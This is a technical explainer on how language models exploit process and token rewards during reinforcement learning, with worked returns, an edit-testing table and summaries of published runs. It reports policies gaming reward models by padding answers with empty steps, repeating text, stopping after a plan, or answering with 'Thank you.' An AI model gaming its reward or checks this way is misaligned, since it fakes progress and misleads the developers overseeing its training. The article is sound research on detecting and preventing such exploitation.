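# How language models exploit step-level and token-level rewards in training, and how to curb it

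## Dense rewards and what it means to exploit them

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring its actions and making the higher-scoring ones more likely. Developers of large language models use it after pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. The model writes answers to prompts, a program or another model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The model being trained is called the policy, an older term for any rule that picks the next action. For a language model, the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word.

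The simplest scheme gives one reward per answer, after the last token. A dense reward comes at many points within the answer, such as after each reasoning step, sentence, or token. It guides the policy in more detail but also gives it more places to collect reward without answering any better. Collecting reward this way is exploitation, a narrower term than the common "reward hacking".

### From a prompt to an update

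A training round begins with a prompt $x$. The policy $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, samples an answer $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ one token at a time, each conditional on the prompt and on everything written so far. Every token has a reward $r_t$, which for many tokens may be zero. The return from token $t$ is the total reward from there to the end:

$$G_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, r_{t'}$$

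The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of distant rewards. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) sets $\gamma$ to 1 for language models, which makes the return a plain sum. The return at token $t$ leaves out earlier rewards, because a token cannot change rewards already given.

REINFORCE, the oldest update rule, raises the log-probability of each token in proportion to its return. Using the raw return makes the updates noisy. If every answer earns between 6 and 8, the rule pushes all of them up, and only the small differences carry information. Subtracting a baseline, the return expected at that point in the text, reduces this noise. The difference is called the advantage, and a token gains probability only if the return from there on is better than expected. The baseline does not bias the update as long as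 it depends only on the text so far, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must sum to one, so a constant push on all of them cancels out on average.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) gets its baseline from a second model, the critic, which learns to predict the return from any partial answer. PPO then estimates each token's advantage from the critic's step-by-step prediction errors. A parameter $\lambda$ controls how far back a reward's influence reaches. At $\lambda = 1$ a token's advantage reflects all the rewards after it, and at $\lambda = 0$ it reflects little beyond the next reward. PPO also clips its updates, so once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction from its value when the policy wrote the answer, moving it further in that direction no longer improves the objective. This limits how much the policy can learn from one batch, but the reference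 point moves with the policy every round, so clipping slows the growth of a bad habit without limiting how far it can eventually go.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without a critic. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and standardises their rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{r(x, y_i) - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one answer in four is correct, with reward 1 against 0, the correct one gets an advantage of about 1.73 and the others about −0.58. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, so standard GRPO cannot reward one step and punish the next. A designer can add up the step scores and use the total as the reward, but the total loses the information about where the answer went wrong, and an answer can still beat the others in its group by having more scored steps.

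### Why one reward at the end gives weak guidance

With a single final reward and no discounting, $G_t$ is the same for every token. If a forty-step solution goes wrong at step thirty, the update penalizes the twenty-nine sound steps as heavily as the faulty one. It also reinforces both errors when a solution makes two that happen to cancel. Good steps appear more often in correct answers, so averaging over enough samples distinguishes them from bad ones, but long answers require a great many samples.

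Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, attribute the credit assignment problem, the difficulty of working out which choices deserve the reward, to this sparsity. They also note that training is unstable early on, when the policy rarely gets anything right. In the extreme case under GRPO, every answer in the group is wrong, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

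A critic can in principle recover some of the detail. If its prediction drops when the policy writes a faulty step, that step's tokens get a negative advantage even though the only reward comes at the end. This depends on the critic being accurate. VinePPO, which Pan and colleagues discuss, drops the critic because of its biased estimates. It instead values each partial answer by averaging the results of fresh continuations sampled from that point.

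However, sparse rewards are a strong alternative on tasks with checkable answers. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a reasoning model, only on rule-based rewards for correct answers and proper format. According to Wang and colleagues, its developers deliberately avoided neural reward models to prevent reward hacking at scale. A designer who adds a dense reward accepts a risk of reward hacking in exchange for faster or finer learning.

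### Four kinds of dense reward

Step scores come from a process reward model (PRM), which reads the prompt and the solution so far and rates the latest step, usually as a number between 0 and 1. Some developers train PRMs on human labels of individual steps, while others automate the labelling. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) had a model write eight continuations from each partial solution and marked the step correct if any of the eight reached the right answer. This kind of label is closer to measuring whether the problem is still solvable from that point than whether the step is valid, and Pan and colleagues treat these as distinct quantities that a PRM may measure.

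Sentence-level scores work the same way. They suit long-form answers because a scorer can judge whether each sentence is accurate or relevant, even though there is no answer key for the whole response.

Some rewards arrive on every token. The most common is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It compares the policy with a frozen reference model, usually the policy's own starting point, and the penalty on each token is $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$. This is positive on average, but it is negative, and so acts as a reward, on any token to which the policy gives a lower probability than the reference does. PPO usually subtracts the penalty from $r_t$ before computing advantages, which makes it literally a dense reward. GRPO keeps it as a separate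 term in the loss. A related term, the entropy bonus, rewards the policy for keeping its distribution over next tokens spread out, so that it continues to try alternatives.

Finally, implicit token rewards use the same log ratio for a different purpose. They compare a model trained on preferred and rejected answers with the reference model it started from. The ratio is high where the tuned model gives a token much more probability than the reference does, and the policy receives that ratio as its reward for writing the token. This requires no token labels, but the reward reflects differences between the two models' probabilities, which may or may not fall on the tokens that matter.

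The sign of these rewards matters as much as their source. A reward that is positive at every step or token favours answers with more of them, and one that is always negative favours stopping sooner. Either effect occurs whether or not the scores are accurate.

### The general objective

Gao and colleagues give a formula that covers most of these designs. In the notation above, and with an explicit weight on the outcome, the policy maximises

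$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\alpha \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x, y_{\le t}) + w\, C(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts $x$ from the training set $\mathcal{D}$ and answers $y$ sampled from the policy, and $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer. The dense reward $r(x, y_{\le t})$ scores the answer up to token $t$; with a PRM it is zero except at the last token of each step. The verified outcome reward $C(x, y)$ is 1 if a program or reference key confirms the final answer and 0 otherwise. The last term is the KL penalty summed over the whole answer, since the log ratio for the answer is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens. The weights $\alpha$, $w$ and $\beta$ set how much each part counts. Gao and colleagues used 1 for the dense reward, 5 for the outcome reward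 and 0.1 for the KL penalty.

With those weights, suppose the policy has just finished a correct solution and can either stop or add a step that restates the result, which the PRM rewards with 0.9. Stopping gives a total reward of 5, and continuing gives 5.9. If the policy currently continues one time in ten, the baseline at that point is 5.09, so continuing has an advantage of +0.81 and stopping has one of −0.09. The update therefore makes the restatement more likely. Raising its probability from one in ten to near certainty adds a KL penalty of only 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23, provided the reference model would also have written the extra step in those words. After the restatement, the policy faces the same choice again.

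Six empty steps that score 0.9 each earn 5.4 in total, more than the reward for a correct final answer. A wrong answer therefore earns a higher total reward than a correct one if it has six more steps and every step in both scores 0.9.

### What counts as exploitation

Agents exploited dense rewards before language models existed. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) tried to teach an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. They used shaping, which adds rewards along the way to speed up learning. According to the notes *reward shaping* (2021), the agent earned a reward for making progress towards the goal and received no penalty for riding away from it. It could therefore earn more by riding in circles than by reaching the goal, because part of every lap headed towards the goal and was rewarded again. A penalty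 for moving away equal to the reward for moving closer would have made the net reward for each lap zero. This is the idea behind potential-based shaping, which adds intermediate rewards without changing which policy is best.

Knox and Stone encountered a related problem in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* and named it "positive circuits". It arises when human trainers tend to give positive reward and the agent discounts the future only slightly. A policy trained on PRM scores between 0 and 1 with $\gamma = 1$ meets both conditions.

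Exploitation is an edit to a language model's answer that raises the return without making the answer better. The edit may add something, such as a restated step, remove something, such as a difficult claim that would probably have scored badly, or only move the boundary between two steps. A designer can therefore check for exploitation by comparing two answers to the same prompt, before any policy has learned to exploit the reward. The definition requires a standard of "better" that is independent of the reward being tested. For mathematics, the verified answer provides most of that standard. For long-form writing, the designer has to decide beforehand what counts (accuracy, coverage, relevance), because otherwise any rise in the score will look like an improvement.

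A PRM will sometimes reject a valid step or accept a false one without being exploited. If these errors are random, they add noise and slow learning but don't push the policy in any particular direction. They become exploitable when they correlate with a feature the policy controls, such as length, phrasing or the number of steps. Training tends to uncover such features because the policy starts to write text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where, as Pan and colleagues put it, the reward model has to extrapolate.

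A policy can exploit a PRM even when the PRM's scores are accurate. The restated step in the arithmetic above is correct, so a score of 0.9 for correctness is reasonable. The automatic labelling described earlier would also mark it as correct, since the right answer can still be reached after a harmless repetition. The problem comes from adding the scores up. When Gao and colleagues used summed PRM scores as a reward, their policy learned to pile up short steps that contributed nothing. A learned model that scored only the finished answer did not cause this behaviour. Adding its score to the verified outcome reward left Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, at 30.57% on MATH, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, against 30.58% with the verified reward alone. The scoring model surely made mistakes too, but it gave only one reward per answer, alongside an exact check, so its mistakes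 had little chance to add up. Results from one small model are thin evidence, but the contrast matches what the formula predicts.

Some patterns earn more step reward legitimately. For example, a policy that rechecks its algebra writes more steps and collects more step scores, but it also catches mistakes. R1-Zero developed self-verification and reflection without step scores, so outcome reward alone can favor longer answers with more checking. A rise in step count is therefore a reason to investigate, but does not by itself prove exploitation.

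A single answer often isn't enough to tell whether a checking step is padding. Checking a solution that was already right doesn't change the answer, so a strict reading of the definition would count the check as padding. It is fairer to judge the habit of checking across all the prompts where the policy shows it. If accuracy drops when the checks are cut and the policy answers without them, they were useful. If accuracy stays the same and the checks never overturn a result, they are padding. Some habits will be useful on hard problems and useless on easy ones, and a per-step reward is the same in both cases.

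## Testing a reward by hand before training

A designer can look for exploits before training by editing answers by hand and checking how the reward changes. The test needs one prompt with one right answer and one wrong answer. The designer computes the return of each answer, then recomputes it after each of six edits: appending padding, repeating a step, splitting a step in two, merging neighbouring steps, deleting steps, and replacing the solution with an opening remark that answers nothing. The policy may find any edit that raises the return.

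Appending, repeating or splitting steps increases the number of scores in an answer, while merging or deleting steps, or giving an empty answer, reduces it. The test needs both kinds of edit because preventing one exploit often encourages the opposite one. It also needs edits to the wrong answer, which show whether the policy can recover the reward it loses by being wrong.

Policies have produced all six in training. Gao and colleagues' policy padded its answers and repeated itself. In *ScalePRM* (2025), policies split simple operations into many small steps when the average step score made up 40% of the reward, and packed whole solutions into one step when the reward divided its credit by the number of steps. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, observed answers with one step and with none, among other exploits. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*,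 trained a small model on one PRM's scores alone, and it ended up writing only a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step.

### Two answers and six edits

Answer A is correct, has four steps that score 0.9 each, and earns an outcome reward of 5. Answer B is wrong, and its steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6. The padding consists of ten steps that score 0.8 each. The example leaves out discounting and the KL penalty.

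The table gives the returns for a reward that sums the step scores and for one that averages them. The calculations assume that a repeated step and both halves of a split step keep the original score, that a merged step takes the lower of the two scores, that the deletion leaves A's final answer in place, and that the opening remark scores 0.9.

| Edit | A, summed | B, summed | A, averaged | B, averaged |
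|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 2.6 | 5.90 | 0.65 |
| Append ten padding steps | 16.6 | 10.6 | 5.83 | 0.76 |
| Repeat the first step | 9.5 | 3.5 | 5.90 | 0.70 |
| Split the first step in two | 9.5 | 3.5 | 5.90 | 0.70 |
| Merge the last two steps | 7.7 | 2.0 | 5.90 | 0.67 |
| Delete the third step | 7.7 | 2.4 | 5.90 | 0.80 |
| Answer nothing | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

When the scores are summed, every edit that adds scores raises the reward for both the right and the wrong answer. The padded wrong answer gets 10.6 and the plain right one gets 8.6. If GRPO samples just these two, the right answer gets an advantage of −1 and the padded wrong one gets +1, so the update trains the policy away from the correct solution.

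A larger outcome reward only increases the number of padding steps needed to close the gap between A and B. With an outcome reward of 5, the gap is 6.0 and eight padding steps close it. With a reward of 20, it takes 27. Appending padding gains 8.0 in either case, because padding does not change whether the final answer is right.

Discounting is no better. If each extra step multiplies later rewards by $\gamma$, a policy that has finished a right solution gets 5 for stopping and $0.8 + 5\gamma$ for adding one padding step first, so padding earns more whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.84. A lower $\gamma$ removes the incentive to pad right solutions, but padding a wrong one still earns reward because there is no outcome reward to delay. A lower $\gamma$ also nearly erases the outcome reward for the early steps of a long solution.

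Averaging corrects the ranking of A and B, since an average of scores between 0 and 1 cannot make up for a missing 5. But all six edits now raise B's reward. An added step raises the average whenever it scores above the current average, so the weakest answers gain the most from padding. Deleting the step with the error raises the average by removing its score of 0.2. Merging keeps the 0.2 but drops the 0.6, which also raises the average because 0.6 is below B's average of 0.65.

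GRPO standardises rewards within each group, so the small size of these gains doesn't matter. In a group of three plain copies of B and one padded copy, the padded copy gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58, exactly what one correct answer and three wrong ones would get. With the verified outcome reward alone, the policy would have learned nothing from this group.

A real test should compute returns with the training code, including its step detection and weights. The designer has to rescore the whole answer after each edit, because an inserted step can change the scores of the steps that follow it. The answers should come from the policy, since a PRM may score polished reference solutions differently. The test also needs more than one prompt to show how often an edit raises the return.

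### The synthetic test by Gao and colleagues

In October 2024 Gao and colleagues used a test of this kind to confirm what they had seen in training. They lengthened a correct solution in three ways. One version had nonsense steps at the end, such as "Step done" and "Step end". Another repeated a step from the middle, and the third repeated the closing sentence with the final answer. They then subtracted the original solution's return from that of each version, for increasing numbers of repetitions. A positive difference means the repetition raises the return.

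Besides plain sums, they tried two corrections that developers had already used against long answers. With $s_k$ for the PRM's score of step $k$ and $K$ for the number of steps, length normalisation pays each step

$$r_k = \frac{s_k}{K}$$

which makes the total the average score. The length penalty pays

$$r_k = s_k - k\,c$$

with a fixed coefficient $c$.

Plain sums and the length penalty both gave much higher returns to the nonsense steps and the repeated middle step. When the closing sentence was repeated enough times, length normalisation and the length penalty both gave the altered solution a higher return than the original. The averaging rule would explain the normalisation result if the PRM scored the closing sentence above the solution's average, which is plausible for a correct final statement. Clip and Delta both limited the returns for nonsense steps and repeated middle steps.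 Clip subtracts a threshold from each score and caps the result at zero, while Delta uses the differences between neighbouring scores as rewards.

Gao and colleagues describe the length penalty as constant for each step, but in their formula it grows with the step number. The two versions fail in different ways. A constant penalty stops padding only if it is at least as large as the padding's score, here 0.8. With a penalty of 0.8, a genuine step that scores 0.9 earns 0.1, and B's total falls to −0.6. Giving no answer then earns 0.1, which is more than the wrong answer earns.

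The growing penalty eventually stops padding from raising the return, but only late in a solution. With $c = 0.05$, a padding step with a score of 0.8 still adds to the return before step 16, and ten such steps raise B's return from 2.1 to 5.35. The penalty also adds up quickly on long solutions without padding. A correct forty-step solution with a score of 0.9 on every step gets 36 from the PRM and 5 for its answer, but loses 41 to the penalty. Its return is 0, which is lower than the 2.1 that the wrong answer B gets without padding.

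### Edits to the content

The six edits test how a reward adds up its scores. Tiwari and colleagues tested whether the scores themselves respond to the right things. They made thousands of edited solutions from ProcessBench, a collection of reasoning traces in which people have marked the errors. Four kinds of edit kept the meaning: rephrasing, adding words, removing words and reordering within a step. The other four should have lowered the score. These paired the solution with an unrelated question, changed the numbers in the question, inserted an unfounded assumption, or removed the question.

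They scored the results with two open PRMs. For Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B they used the last step's score as the reward for the answer, and for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B the lowest step score. Changes in wording had little effect on either model's scores, with average changes between −0.01 and −0.04. An unfounded assumption lowered the score by 0.78 on average with the Qwen model, but by only 0.15 with Skywork's. Removing the question lowered it by 0.07 and 0.20, respectively. If a PRM's score barely changes when the question is removed, the PRM can hardly tell whether a tidy solution answers that question.

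The results for unrelated questions are harder to interpret. According to the paper's text, Skywork reliably penalizes the mismatch and Qwen largely misses it, but the summary table shows a larger average drop for Qwen (0.32) than for Skywork (0.20). A designer who uses either model should rerun that test.

Tiwari and colleagues also used an optimiser, guided by the PRM's gradients, to search for 100 tokens that would raise the scores of eight flawed solutions to problems from AIME, a demanding American mathematics competition. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model, the average score rose from 0.24 to 0.95. The same tokens, mostly formatting and connectives such as "Therefore", raised the average on eight unseen problems from 0.31 to 0.92. On the unseen problems, the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model's average rose only from 0.32 to 0.38, and Qwen's fell. Eight problems is a small sample,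 and a policy has no access to the gradients, but the search found tokens that few designers would have tried by hand.

### Potential-based shaping

No list of edits covers everything a policy can write, but for one family of dense rewards a theorem does. A potential is a function $\Phi(s)$ that assigns a number to every state $s$. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far. The shaping reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

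$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that adding $F$ to any reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. They also proved that an added reward of any other form may make a worse policy optimal, unless one assumes more about the task. For instance, a bonus given once for reaching a milestone cannot accumulate, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that it can still change which course of action receives the most reward.

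The reason is a sum that cancels. Over an answer that passes through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$, the shaping rewards add up to

$$\sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \gamma^i \left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{i+1}) - \Phi(s_i)\right] = \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel. The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ depends only on the prompt and affects all answers to it equally, but the final potential $\Phi(s_N)$ depends on how the answer ended, so it can change which answer is best.

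*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which an agent can end in one of two states. The first has a true reward of 0 and a potential of 1000, and the second has a true reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the first is worth $1000\gamma$ and the second $100 + 10\gamma$, so for any $\gamma$ above about 0.1 the agent prefers the state with no true reward. Setting the last shaping reward to zero does not help, because the potentials one step earlier can cause the same distortion. The potential itself has to be zero wherever an episode stops, including when it is cut off after a fixed number of steps. For a language model, the potential must be zero at the end of both finished answers and answers truncated at the token limit.

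Klassen (2016) states the same condition for undiscounted tasks in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. One of his diagrams still gives the goal a potential of 9, but this is harmless there because every episode ends at that goal and receives the same 9. Language model episodes don't share an end state, since each finished answer is a different state.

A PRM's score for the latest step can serve as a potential. With $\gamma = 1$ and a starting potential of 0, answer B receives 0.9, 0, −0.7 and 0.4 for its four steps, and −0.6 for stopping. The total is 0, and it stays 0 after any of the six edits. A gets 5 with or without padding. If the designer leaves out the final −0.6, B gets 0.6, padded B gets 0.8 and the opening remark gets 0.9. The policy then learns to end with whatever step the PRM scores highest.

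For language models, the guarantee depends entirely on the final potential being zero. Unlike a cyclist, who can return to the same spot, a policy generating text never visits the same state twice, because the text only grows. The running total of any step rewards is therefore a potential, and the plain sum of PRM scores already has the form $F$ with $\gamma = 1$. The sum fails because its final potential, 3.6 for A and 11.6 for padded A, is not zero.

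The guarantee does not require an accurate PRM. According to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), it also holds when the potential changes during training, so a designer can keep improving the PRM. Klassen notes that shaping lowers the value of every policy at a state by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$. Shaping therefore preserves the ranking of imperfect policies too, which matters because training a language model never reaches the optimum, but it also preserves the flaws of the original reward.

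A fully safe shaping reward may do very little. Under standard GRPO, where each answer gets one total, the shaping adds the same constant to every answer in the group, and standardising removes it. Under PPO with $\lambda = 1$ and an accurate critic, the baseline cancels the shaping, so the advantages don't change. Wiewiora proved a related result in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. A learner with shaping makes the same updates as one without it whose initial value estimates already include the potential. Shaping therefore helps by giving a critic that is still inaccurate a better first guess at the values.

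This may be why applications to language models tend to keep the form of potential-based shaping but lose part of its guarantee. *TACO* (2026), a method for training models that use tools, rewards the change in a trial answer's correctness after a tool call. This reward is a difference of potentials, but the method applies it to whole answers under GRPO, and the paper uses the theorem only to argue that the design is sound.

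*Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2025) departs further from the theorem. Its potential is the logarithm of the estimated probability that the reasoning is still on a path to the right answer. The step rewards add up to the potential at the last step, which is zero only if the reward model is certain of success. The total therefore acts as a learned reward for the outcome, and the policy can exploit its errors. Each step reward is the logarithm of a probability, so it is never positive and appending a step cannot raise the return. Deleting a step can raise it, unless the reward model gives lower rewards to the steps after the gap.

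## How policies earn step scores by repeating, padding and stopping early

Editing answers by hand shows which changes raise a reward, and training runs show which of those changes policies learn to make. In the published runs, policies padded their answers or copied parts of them when another step was likely to raise the reward, and stopped at the plan or wrote no solution at all when another step was likely to lower it.

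### Padding

Gao and colleagues documented padding in the most detail. They used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on math questions from MathInstruct. The reward was the sum of a PRM's step scores, plus 5 for a verified answer. The PRM started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. During training, the answers grew much longer and the number of steps rose sharply, while the steps shrank until some held only a single word or an emoji.

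In one sample, the policy had to find the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35, … (it is 99). Its first five steps were "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers", "Establish formula", "Plug numbers into formula" and "Solve". None of them contained a formula or a calculation, but the PRM scored them between 0.93 and 0.98. The last three steps, an emoji, "ready" and "nothing", scored 0.20, 0.12 and 0.13. The answer's return was 146.42. No step can score more than 1, so the answer must have had at least 142 steps. The verified reward made up at most 3.4% of the return.

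The high scores at the start probably come from Gao and colleagues' automatic labelling, which marks a step as correct if any of eight continuations succeeds. If the model that writes the continuations solves a problem one time in four, a step that contributes nothing is still marked correct 90% of the time, because that is the chance that at least one of the eight succeeds.

Gao and colleagues conclude that the PRM cannot recognise meaningless repetition as poor, but in this sample it scored the last steps at about an eighth of the opening ones. The policy still gained by continuing, because 0.12 is more than the zero it would have earned by stopping. A more accurate PRM would therefore have reduced the reward for padding, but would have removed it only if the scores fell to zero or below.

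Gao and colleagues do not say why the steps shrank. A likely reason is that the PRM rewards each step, while an answer has a maximum length in tokens. In 1,000 tokens, twenty careful 50-token steps scoring 0.9 each total 18, while two hundred 5-token fragments scoring 0.15 each total 30. Mathematical reasoning needs long steps, so training favors the fragments over it and accuracy falls. If the policy had solved each problem first and padded afterwards, accuracy would have held up.

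The table shows accuracy on MATH for several versions of the reward. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, while sampling draws it at random according to the policy's probabilities.

| Reward in training | Epoch | Greedy accuracy (%) | Sampled accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Verified outcome only | 5 | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Verified outcome + PRM scores | 1 | 11.16 | 14.68 |
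| Verified outcome + normalised PRM scores | 2 | 29.66 | 27.14 |
| Verified outcome + normalised PRM scores | 5 | 12.36 | 12.84 |

The figure of 11.16 comes after only one epoch, a single pass through the training questions. Gao and colleagues reported this result because accuracy fell further in later epochs. The summed scores more than cancelled the benefit of the verified reward, since the policy ended up much less accurate than the model it started from.

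Greedy accuracy is normally higher than sampled accuracy, as it is for the starting model. In both damaged policies it is lower, which suggests that padding had become the most probable way to answer and that random sampling sometimes avoided it. Greedy accuracy fell 13.7 points from the starting model in that first epoch, but sampled accuracy fell only 2.1, so a designer who looked only at sampled answers could have missed most of the damage.

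Normalising the scores only delayed the fall in accuracy. After two epochs the policy nearly matched the one trained on the verified reward alone, but its accuracy dropped steeply from the third epoch onwards. Gao and colleagues took the method from DeepSeekMath, an earlier mathematics model. It is separate from dividing by the number of steps, which they tested on synthetic solutions. Subtracting an average from every score means that a below-average step reduces the total reward, but a padding step that scores above average still increases it. If the average comes from the current batch, it also falls as padding spreads, and steps that used to reduce the reward start to increase it.

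Gao and colleagues also trained 7-billion-parameter models, but they report no results for the plain sum on those.

### Repetition

Larger policies fail in a similar way. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on step rewards alone, without a verified reward, using two kinds of reward model. One was an ordinary PRM, which classifies each step as right or wrong. The other was a process Q-value model (PQM), which learns to rank the steps of a solution against one another. With both, the reward climbed quickly while accuracy fell, and the answers became very long. Their measure of copying, a repeat score that runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the same short word sequences recur, came close to 1 in both runs.

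They also report that on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, the policy trained with the PRM reached 71.6% and the one trained with PQM 72.0%, against 76.2% for a policy trained only on verified answers. Of the thirty problems on the 2024 AIME, the policies solved three, four and nine respectively. Accuracy collapsed early in both step-reward runs, so their scores presumably come from checkpoints saved before the worst of the drop.

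Zhang and colleagues also counted phrases such as "rethink" and "let's check" per thousand tokens to see whether the longer answers contained any checking. The count hardly rose in the two failed runs, which used the PRM and PQM, and their extra text was mostly copying. Under the researchers' own reward model, described in an earlier section, the count rose steadily together with accuracy. The count is only a rough guide, because a policy could just as easily pad an answer with "let's check" as with other text.

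A copy of a correct step is also correct, so a PRM has no basis for scoring it lower. The KL penalty may not do much to prevent copying either. Language models tend to continue patterns already in the text, so after a few copies the reference model probably gives the next copy a high probability too, which shrinks the penalty for writing it. Zhang and colleagues set the KL penalty's weight to 0.001 in their runs, a hundredth of the weight Gao and colleagues used.

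Policies can also learn to repeat themselves when the reward does not add up scores. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained models to critique two responses to a prompt and name the better one. Each model earns a reward for picking the response that people preferred, plus a process reward if its critique resembles one written by a person. Another language model extracts the main points from both critiques and measures how well they match. The process reward is a single yes-or-no bonus per answer, so writing more cannot earn a second one.

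In long runs, the policy nevertheless learned to write the same critique over and over, which made its answers excessively long, raised the process reward and lowered the accuracy of its verdicts. Wang and colleagues describe this in an appendix without giving numbers or explaining it, but their formula suggests an explanation. They measured the match with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the policy's points that match a human point) with recall (the share of human points that the policy covers), and they gave the bonus when F1 was above 0.5.

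Suppose a person made two points and the policy made four, one of which matches. Precision is 0.25, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.33, so the policy gets no bonus. If the policy repeats its matching point three more times and the scorer counts every copy, precision rises to 4/7 and F1 to 0.53, which earns the bonus even though the critique is no better.

An earlier version of the reward used recall alone. The policy responded by listing many different points, since an extra point can raise recall but never lower it, and its benchmark results got worse. To stop the copying, Wang and colleagues instructed the scoring model to first check each critique for repeated arguments. This is a reasonable fix for exact copies, but the policy could still restate an argument in different words, which the scorer would also have to recognise.

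### Planning without solving

Extra steps increase the total reward when their scores are positive. The PRM that Cheng and colleagues trained could also give negative scores, so a policy rewarded with their sum could gain by leaving out the steps where mistakes happen. For example, one wrong answer from their training has nine steps, of which the first three only plan the solution and the other six carry it out. Cheng and colleagues report the return for each step without discounting, baseline or KL penalty, so the scores can be calculated from the differences between neighbouring returns.

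| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.90 | −0.53 | 0.70 | −0.70 | −0.22 | −0.32 |
| Return | 2.54 | 1.57 | 0.82 | −0.17 | −1.07 | −0.54 | −1.24 | −0.54 | −0.32 |

The three planning steps have positive returns and every solution step has a negative one, so the update makes planning more likely and solving less likely. It even discourages steps 4 and 6, which the PRM scored highly, because they lead into steps with errors. If the answer had ended after step 3, its total would have been 2.71 instead of 2.54. The policy therefore gets a higher total by stopping right after the plan, even though the PRM scored every step sensibly.

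In a later answer, the policy was asked for the value of a sum of three trigonometric terms, which is 12, and wrote seven steps with headings. It recommended rewriting the terms with identities, combining constants, and looking for relationships between the angles. The last step has a heading for the final value, but contains only an instruction to add the results together, with no number. Gao and colleagues' padded sample opens with similar steps, but there the policy kept writing because every further step still earned a positive score.

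A PRM trained on correctness is poorly suited to catching padding. Cheng and colleagues trained theirs on PRM800K, a dataset in which people judged whether each step of a solution was correct. Unlike a calculation, advice such as "combine the constant terms" makes no claim that could be false, so the policy's safest way to score well is to write steps that contribute the least to the solution.

Better error detection would not necessarily help, because a policy that makes no claims leaves no errors to find. Cheng and colleagues' PRM was trained to find errors and did it well. On ProcessBench, the collection of marked reasoning traces, it reached an average F1 of 57.5 for finding the first error in a solution, slightly above the previous best of 56.5.

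### Answers with no solution in them

Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum of step scores with min-form credit, which sets an answer's return by its lowest-scored step, so adding steps cannot raise it. This delayed exploitation considerably. With PRM scores as the only reward, the policy improved at first, but at training step 270 the PRM reward rose while the verified reward, which they recorded but did not train on, fell sharply. The policy had begun to answer mathematics problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or an empty response. Every run they trained on PRM scores alone ended in this kind of exploitation.

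Cheng and colleagues blame the way a PRM reads. Like most language models that generate text, a PRM processes an answer from left to right, and what it computes at one token can draw only on that token and those before it. The score of step $k$ is therefore

$$s_k = f(x, y_{\le t_k})$$

where $t_k$ is the position of the last token in the step. Whatever comes after $t_k$ is not an input. If one answer opens with "Thank you." and then solves the problem, and another opens with "Thank you." and stops, both get the same score for that step. A polite opening contains no error, so the score is high. In a full solution, later steps would bring the return down if they were wrong. When there are none, the high score stands.

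Min-form credit makes this worse in one respect, because adding a step can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged. Suppose "Thank you." scores 0.9. A complete and correct solution with one step at 0.8 earns less than that. If the reward were a sum of positive scores, the full solution would earn more than "Thank you.", but a padded response would earn more than either.

Cheng and colleagues' argument that the problem is inevitable with current PRMs holds for steps in the middle of an answer, but it does not rule out judging the whole answer. Training code computes the rewards after the policy has finished writing, so a designer can add a score at the end-of-answer marker, where the reward model has the whole text as its input. An outcome reward model, which can also read from left to right, does this. To work, it would need training examples in which short and empty answers are labelled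 as failures. A verified reward is a simpler way to address the same problem, and Cheng and colleagues found that providing one for a tenth of their problems was enough to keep training stable.

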